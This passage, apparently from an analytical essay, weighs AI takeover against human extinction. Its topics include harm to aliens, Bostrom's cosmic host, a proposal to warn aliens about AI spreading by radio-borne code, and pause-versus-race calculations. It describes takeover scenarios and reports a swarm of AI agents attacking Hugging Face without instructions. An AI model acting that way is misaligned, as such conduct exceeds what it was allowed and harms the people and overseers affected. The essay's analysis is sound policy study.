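A human-led civilisation that settled other galaxies would take empty space from aliens as surely as an AI would, and it might also harm the aliens it met. Naudé quotes the geographer Jared Diamond, who warned that aliens might treat us as we have treated unfamiliar peoples and apes, whom we have killed, infected, displaced and enslaved. Even a well-meaning civilisation might do harm. Naudé also cites an argument that a peaceful species should settle its neighbourhood in self-defence, because a hostile one could evolve on some distant planet. He recommends developing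 AI faster, partly as a precaution against AIs that aliens have built.

Soares expects our descendants to behave much better. People have come to care about a wider range of beings over time, and he thinks they would care about weak aliens even if the aliens didn't care about them. If a stronger species were about to annihilate a weaker one inside its own territory, he would want humans to bargain for the victims' safety. However, if people found something that looked vaguely alive but clearly wasn't sentient, he imagines they would keep some of it in museums and clear away the rest.

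Humans might also never expand into space. In the Overcoming Bias post *To Beat Aliens, We Must Become Aliens*, Hanson worries that some future generation, afraid that its descendants will lose their humanity, will use a world government to stop further change and expansion. He regards this as a serious loss, but it would spare any aliens who would have been in the way.

For extraterrestrial civilisations, how takeover compares with human extinction depends on who else would reach them. Suppose the region that Earth's successors would reach first contains 100 inhabited, defenceless planets. A misaligned AI would destroy or subjugate 90 of them, and a human-led civilisation 20. If humans died out, others would reach a fraction *s* of the planets and harm half of those they reached. These figures are invented because the real ones are unknown.

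| What happens on Earth | Planets harmed if *s* = 0.1 | Planets harmed if *s* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over and expands | 90 | 90 |
| Humans expand | 20 | 20 |
| Humans die out without successors | 5 | 35 |

Takeover is the worst outcome in both columns. Human expansion is also worse for these aliens than human extinction when *s* is 0.1, but it is better when *s* is 0.7, because humans get there before someone crueller does. If humans would treat aliens as badly as the AI would, the first two rows would be identical. The harm would then come from expansion itself, and takeover would be worse than extinction on this count but no worse than the future most people hope for.

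### Why harm to aliens should count

The simplest reason to count harm to aliens is that, if they can suffer and enjoy their lives, killing them is bad for the same reasons that killing people is. For a total utilitarian, though, the inhabitants of a few planets hardly affect whether AI takeover is worse than extinction. A settled galaxy could hold vastly more welfare than any home planet, so on that view most of the loss is the welfare that could have existed in space that is now empty.

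A person-affecting view gives nearly the opposite result. It counts harm to aliens alive when the AI arrives, since they would have existed whatever happened on Earth, but not the loss of aliens who never exist because the AI took their space. On Greenblatt's figures, a takeover would kill about four billion fewer people than extinction would. Killing four billion aliens with lives as good as ours would cancel that advantage, and a single planet as populous as Earth would have more than that many. The total should exclude aliens whom another expanding civilisation would have killed anyway if humans had gone extinct.

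Another reason is that people and peoples may have a right not to lose their home, whatever happens to total welfare. Such a right clearly covers an inhabited planet, but much less clearly covers stars a species has never visited. Someone who cares mainly about rights could therefore think that taking empty space is fair and that destroying a civilisation is a grave wrong. Confining a civilisation to the territory it already has falls in between. Soares thinks fairness towards aliens may matter a great deal to humans, but not so much that a civilisation with three times its neighbour's territory should hand over stars to make the shares equal.

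Rights also affect responsibility. A nuclear war that killed everyone would kill many people who had no say in it, but all of its human victims would at least have lived on the planet where the decision was made. Aliens harmed by a misaligned AI would have had no chance to object to its creation. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (2025) claims that developers of superintelligence are wagering the future of "every living world within our region of the cosmos". This is true if such worlds exist, and even the possibility that they exist is a reason for caution.

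### Cooperating with distant strangers

A further argument applies even to people who would otherwise care nothing for aliens' goals. It is evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that our own choices are evidence about the choices of distant agents who reason as we do. Suppose we can give up 1 unit of what we value to make sure that no AI of ours seizes our neighbours' space, and that this saves 3 units of what they value. Somewhere beyond our reach, another civilisation that reasons as we do faces the same choice, and its neighbours happen to share our values. If taking the precaution makes it *r* more probable that the other civilisation takes it too, the expected gain to our values is

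3*r* − 1

The precaution is worthwhile if *r* is above one third. Under causal decision theory, it is never worthwhile on these grounds, because our choice has no effect on other civilisations' choices and the only result is a loss of 1. Even those who accept evidential decision theory can doubt that *r* is large, because whether anyone builds a dangerous AI depends on competition between companies and governments, and few of the people involved are reasoning about distant civilisations.

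*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a broader argument. The "cosmic host" is whatever entity or group has the most influence at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the people running a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, because there are several independent ways it could. Its members might share norms, either because advanced minds come to want similar things or because they predict one another's choices and coordinate. Even a host that can't reach us could reward or penalise us through things we care about elsewhere, depending on how it expects us to act.

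Bostrom gives moral as well as prudential reasons to respect these norms. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment on a train wants the window open, he says, you may have reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. He therefore wants any superintelligence we build to be a good cosmic citizen, cooperative and modest in its demands, which an AI that seized everything within reach would not be. He suggests that humans would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. If misaligned AIs tend always to want more, the cosmic host would probably prefer us to succeed at alignment.

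He doesn't think this settles the matter. If nearly all alignment failures led to the same goal, and most members of the host had themselves come from such failures, the host might welcome another. The host may also want our region to have a superintelligence, so it wouldn't necessarily be pleased by an empty Earth. It could prefer a takeover by an AI with limited wants to extinction, and extinction to a takeover by a quarrelsome AI.

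*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) objects that the idea needs better support for its assumptions about what superintelligences would want, whether aliens would be rational and expansionist, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. The idea also faces a moral difficulty, because a host could be powerful and united but still wrong, and then prudence would be the only reason to obey it.

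There may be no aliens close enough for an AI to harm directly, and Bostrom himself says that aliens in the observable universe are "arguably not even likely". This weakens the arguments from welfare and rights in proportion to the probability that no aliens are within reach. It weakens the arguments from evidential cooperation and the cosmic host much less, because they require only that the universe be very large. Those two arguments depend on contested views about decision theory, so doubts about aliens and doubts about decision theory mostly apply to different arguments and can't simply be added together.

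### The proposal to warn them

*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* suggests that a misaligned AI might spread fastest by radio, sending aliens a message containing code or building instructions that would put a copy of it in control of their civilisation. It proposes that people could broadcast a warning first, telling listeners never to run or build anything from a message sent from Earth until they had made sure that no hostile AI controlled the planet.

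According to the proposal, the warning would benefit humans too. An AI considering a takeover would expect to gain less from it if other civilisations were on their guard. The warning could also ask aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well, which would give it a selfish reason to spare people. Existing transmitters, such as those NASA uses to contact distant spacecraft, could send the signal. Under the proposal, remote targets such as the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, are better because listeners there would have more time to prepare. If the warning made them ignore the AI's signals, the AI would have to send ships, which at 90 per cent of light speed would arrive about 280,000 years after the warning.

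One reader objected that only a civilisation at roughly our level would benefit, since a less advanced one couldn't receive the message and a more advanced one wouldn't need it. If that stage lasts 200 years on a planet that has life for a billion, the chance of reaching it at the right moment is one in five million. The reply was that the possible benefit is enormous and a broadcast costs little. Another reader asked how large a receiver in Andromeda would have to be to pick up the signal, and nobody produced a calculation. Others worried that the warning would encourage an AI to expand sooner or give aliens the idea of building one. The proposal acknowledges that the plan would look strange to most people and could damage the credibility of those who work on AI safety.

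The oldest objection to messaging aliens is that it reveals our location. The science fiction writer David Brin (2021) thinks it illogical to expect the younger, weaker civilisation to risk making contact, since it faces the most unknown dangers. The proposal's reply is that the Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, so anyone able to harm us probably knows about us already. But atmospheric oxygen shows only that there is life here. A message warning that we may soon release a machine that destroys civilisations would give any powerful neighbour a new reason to stop us. Neighbours close enough to act in time would also have the most to fear if they waited.

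## What the ranking implies for racing and pausing

Racing to build advanced AI raises the chance of a takeover, while pausing leaves humanity without AI's help against other dangers for longer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that a superintelligence with the goals its makers intended could help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. How much the ranking of the two catastrophes should affect this choice depends on how people choose under uncertainty.

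### Choosing by the worst case

Maximin is the rule of picking the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Racing could end in takeover, or in extinction if a war or pandemic comes before the AI. A pause could also end in extinction, or in takeover unless the pause is so complete that nobody ever builds a dangerous AI. The table gives the maximin choice in each case.

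| Ranking | Pause rules out takeover | Pause only makes takeover less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover is worse than extinction | Pause, since racing risks takeover and a pause risks only extinction | Tie, since either could end in takeover |
| They are equally bad | Tie | Tie |
| Takeover is less bad than extinction | Tie, since either could end in extinction | Tie, since either could end in extinction |

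The ranking counts against racing in only one of the six cases, and real pauses are unlikely to fit that case, because a pause that ruled out takeover would have to last forever and stop every secret project. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, as Bostrom points out, and takeover becomes possible again once anyone builds it.

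Maximin would favor racing if AI takeover were less bad than extinction from other causes and racing ruled out such extinction. But racing can't rule it out, because a pathogen could escape before the AI is ready.

Maximin is also hard to accept as a general rule. Suppose a pause cut the chance of takeover from 40 per cent to 1 per cent and had no effect on any other risk. Under maximin, pausing and racing would still be equally good. The result also changes if people consider worse possibilities. If an AI might torture the survivors of a takeover, that becomes the worst outcome, and the comparison between an ordinary takeover and extinction no longer matters.

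### Weighing by probability

The alternative is to multiply each loss by its probability. Suppose a pause lowers the chance of takeover by *t* percentage points and raises the chance of extinction by *e* points. Let *k* be the loss from takeover divided by the loss from extinction. The pause improves the expected future if

*e* < *k* × *t*

If other civilisations would inherit 70 per cent of our space and use it as well as humans would, while the AI would create nothing, *k* is about 3.3. A pause that cuts the chance of takeover by 1 point is then worth having even if it raises extinction risk by as much as 3.3 points. A pause at that limit lowers the chance of a good human-led future by 2.3 points, so it makes sense only to someone confident that other civilisations would use the space well.

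If extinction is instead 3.3 times as bad as takeover, a pause would have to cut the chance of takeover by 3.3 percentage points to make up for each percentage point it adds to the chance of extinction from other causes.

Applying the ranking to a pause requires an estimate of how much extinction risk the pause would add. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty over a century, or about 0.33 percentage points per decade if spread evenly. If AI would have removed that risk immediately, a ten-year pause adds the full 0.33 points.

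| Takeover compared with extinction | Added extinction risk that a 1-point cut in takeover offsets | Cut in takeover that justifies a ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times as bad | 3.3 points | 0.1 points |
| Equally bad | 1 point | 0.33 points |
| Half as bad | 0.5 points | 0.67 points |
| 0.3 times as bad | 0.3 points | 1.1 points |

The ranking affects the choice only for people who expect ten years of safety research to cut the chance of takeover by between about 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points. Someone who expects a cut of 5 points should favour the pause in every row, and someone who expects no cut, perhaps because researchers would learn little without more advanced systems to study, should oppose it in every row. The range would be wider if the pause made extinction more likely, for instance by provoking a war over cheating, and narrower if Ord's figure is too high, as some researchers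 think.

The calculation so far leaves out the ordinary deaths that advanced AI might have prevented during the pause. It also assumes that avoiding a catastrophe leads to a good human-led future. If people expect less of humanity but just as much of aliens, *k* rises, for instance from 3.3 to 8 when the human-led future is worth 0.8. If they also lower their estimate for aliens by the same proportion, *k* returns to 3.3. Pessimism about humanity therefore strengthens the case for a pause only when it doesn't apply equally to aliens.

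A ratio of 3.3 also implies that launching an AI with a 30 per cent chance of taking over, and otherwise a good future, has an expected value of 0.7, the same as human extinction. Someone who cared only about distant space would therefore prefer extinction to launching an AI with a higher risk. Many people will find this hard to believe, which is a good reason not to decide the question by the fate of distant space alone.

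In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) considers how long to pause by weighing the danger that builds up while people wait against the one-off danger of launching a superintelligence. In this model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a safe launch by the same proportion as that year's risk from other causes. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

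If takeover is worse than extinction, it is worth waiting longer. If an AI has a 5 per cent chance of taking over and Ord's figure is the only other risk, waiting another year is worthwhile when it cuts that chance by more than about 0.03 percentage points, assuming the two catastrophes are equally bad. If takeover is 3.3 times as bad as extinction, a cut of 0.008 percentage points is enough.

### Accepting a risk of nuclear war to stop AI

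In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky (2023) replied in the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* that six months was far too short. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, and Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe, in the sense of not killing literally everyone, could easily take at least half as long.

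He wanted governments to shut down all the large computer clusters that train AI, with no exceptions for their own militaries. He also wanted them to cap the computing power anyone could use for training and lower the cap as methods improved. In a passage that Futurism quotes, he wrote that if a country outside the agreement built such a cluster, other governments should fear a shooting war less than a broken moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

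VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* presented this as a preference for nuclear war, and says he called for threats to use nuclear weapons on countries that won't stop. The narrower proposal in the passages above is that governments bomb data centres and accept that a nuclear power might retaliate, as they already do when they promise to defend an ally.

The case for the policy doesn't depend on takeover being worse than extinction, because even a very large nuclear war would probably not cause extinction. If a war killed five billion of the world's eight billion people, with a one in twenty chance that humanity never recovered, it would be one twentieth as bad as takeover to someone who cares only about the long-term future and thinks takeover is exactly as bad as extinction. That person should accept up to 20 percentage points of added risk of this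 war to cut the chance of takeover by one point.

For someone who counts only people now alive, the limit is much lower. If the AI would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky expects, a 1-point cut in takeover risk offsets 1.6 points of risk of such a war. If it would kill half of humanity, as Greenblatt estimates, the war would kill more people, and the cut offsets only 0.8 points.

Disagreement about how likely AI is to kill everyone matters even more. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of the essay wrote that almost everyone would call the proposals deranged if the risk were about 1 per cent and support them if it were 50 per cent or more. Under the break-even condition, if the two catastrophes are equally bad, a ban that removed a 1 per cent risk of takeover could justify at most 1 percentage point of extinction risk, while one that removed a 50 per cent risk could justify 50. Treating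 takeover as 3.3 times as bad as extinction multiplies these limits by only 3.3, while raising the estimated risk from 1 to 50 per cent multiplies the limit by 50.

The same participant worried that a ban would delay life-extending medicine, cause technological stagnation and lead to "GPU imperialism", in which a few powers police everyone else's computer chips. In *bruce's Shortform*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, bruce asked which superpower Yudkowsky would trust to identify a rogue data centre, and compared the idea to failed military interventions abroad. He also thought it would be hard to persuade the public that training an AI is more dangerous than a nuclear exchange. His question about identifying data centres is harder to answer, because a government that bombs the wrong building risks war without making takeover less likely.

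### The cost of delay to people alive now

Barnett argues for much less delay. He thinks human extinction caused by AI would be bad mainly because it would kill everyone alive at the time. But nearly everyone alive today will die within several decades anyway unless medicine improves radically, and he doesn't think extinction would be far worse than that. Advanced AI might cure ageing and make people much richer. He notes that most people accept a more than 1 per cent lifetime chance of dying in a car crash for much smaller benefits. He suspects that delay would harm the present generation on balance if AI had less than about a one in three chance of causing extinction or something similarly bad.

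The one in three figure appears in a model by the economist Charles Jones and depends on how much people gain from becoming very rich. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, a gamble with a one in three chance of extinction can be worth taking. If wellbeing levels off, even infinite wealth adds little, and the acceptable risk is far smaller. The acceptable risk rises again if AI also helps people live longer, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra income does.

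Barnett answers the objection that radical life extension is speculative by arguing that extinction by AI is speculative too, and that both depend on AI becoming very powerful. That is a fair point about power, but the timing may differ. An AI could release a virus as soon as it had designed one, while a treatment for ageing would probably need years of clinical trials before it reached most people.

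Bostrom's 2026 paper makes a similar case with explicit models. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and the average person has about 40 years left. If AI could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, launching it immediately gives people more expected years of life than never launching it when

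(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If AI would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 per cent. The 97 per cent figure depends almost entirely on the assumed gain and on treating 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40. Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, so he also runs versions of the calculation in which additional years are worth less.

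He then allows for safety research that makes AI less dangerous over time. In the simplest version, if research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, that takes a little over nine years. If it starts at 10 per cent, the best choice is to launch at once, because a year's delay would lose more life to ordinary deaths than the added safety would save.

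In these models, caring less about the distant future usually makes the best launch date later, and expecting a better quality of life after AI arrives makes it earlier. The old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable.

Bostrom's more detailed model supports reaching advanced AI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors, so each month of work would improve safety more. He also lists many ways a badly run pause could do harm. It might drive research into secret or military projects, lead to oppressive enforcement, or turn into a permanent ban. Hardware might also keep improving during the pause, which would make progress explosive when it ended.

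In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* a case for AI accelerationism, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote its surgery metaphor to support going faster and ignore its disclaimers. Bostrom answered that he was examining one moral view in isolation and would not endorse that view all things considered. The paper also deliberately leaves out aliens and digital minds, two of the main considerations in ranking takeover against extinction.

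His models mostly treat an AI disaster as death for everyone, though he notes that many people might survive one. If many would survive, a pause is harder to justify for the sake of people now alive. If AI would end all death on the day it launched, a ten-year delay would lead to about 620 million more deaths, at 170,000 a day. If a takeover would kill all eight billion people, the delay has to lower the chance of takeover by nearly 8 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it causes. If a takeover would kill only half of them, the delay has to lower the chance by nearly 16 points. Slower or partial medical progress would reduce both figures.

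A total utilitarian would see the same delay very differently, because waiting ten years would lose only about two billionths of the reachable universe. On that view, almost any reduction in the chance of takeover is worth the wait, provided that nothing else destroys humanity first.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He thought that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models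 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI agreeing with Amodei. But the newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to protect American dominance.

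On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed laws that would include a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic also postponed the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026).

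The next day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible and seeking an international agreement. He thought making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He estimated that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He also estimated that Anthropic's postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated this effect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more hopeful about the US slowing down alone. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models, so a US slowdown would slow them as well.

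None of these plans would rule out takeover, so maximin gives no reason to choose between them and racing. Weighing the probabilities makes short delays easy to justify. A two-month delay would add less than 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk on Ord's figure. About 10 million people would die of ordinary causes in that time. Even if AI could have saved them all, a cut of 0.25 percentage points in the chance of a takeover that killed half of humanity would save as many lives in expectation.

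A pause of many years has to reduce risk by much more to be worthwhile, particularly for someone who counts only people now alive. It could also let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, which is partly why Amodei opposes stopping. Anyone who shares that fear has to compare takeover and extinction with an outcome the ranking leaves out, permanent rule by a human dictatorship. People would survive and humans would still control the future, but most people would have no share in that control.
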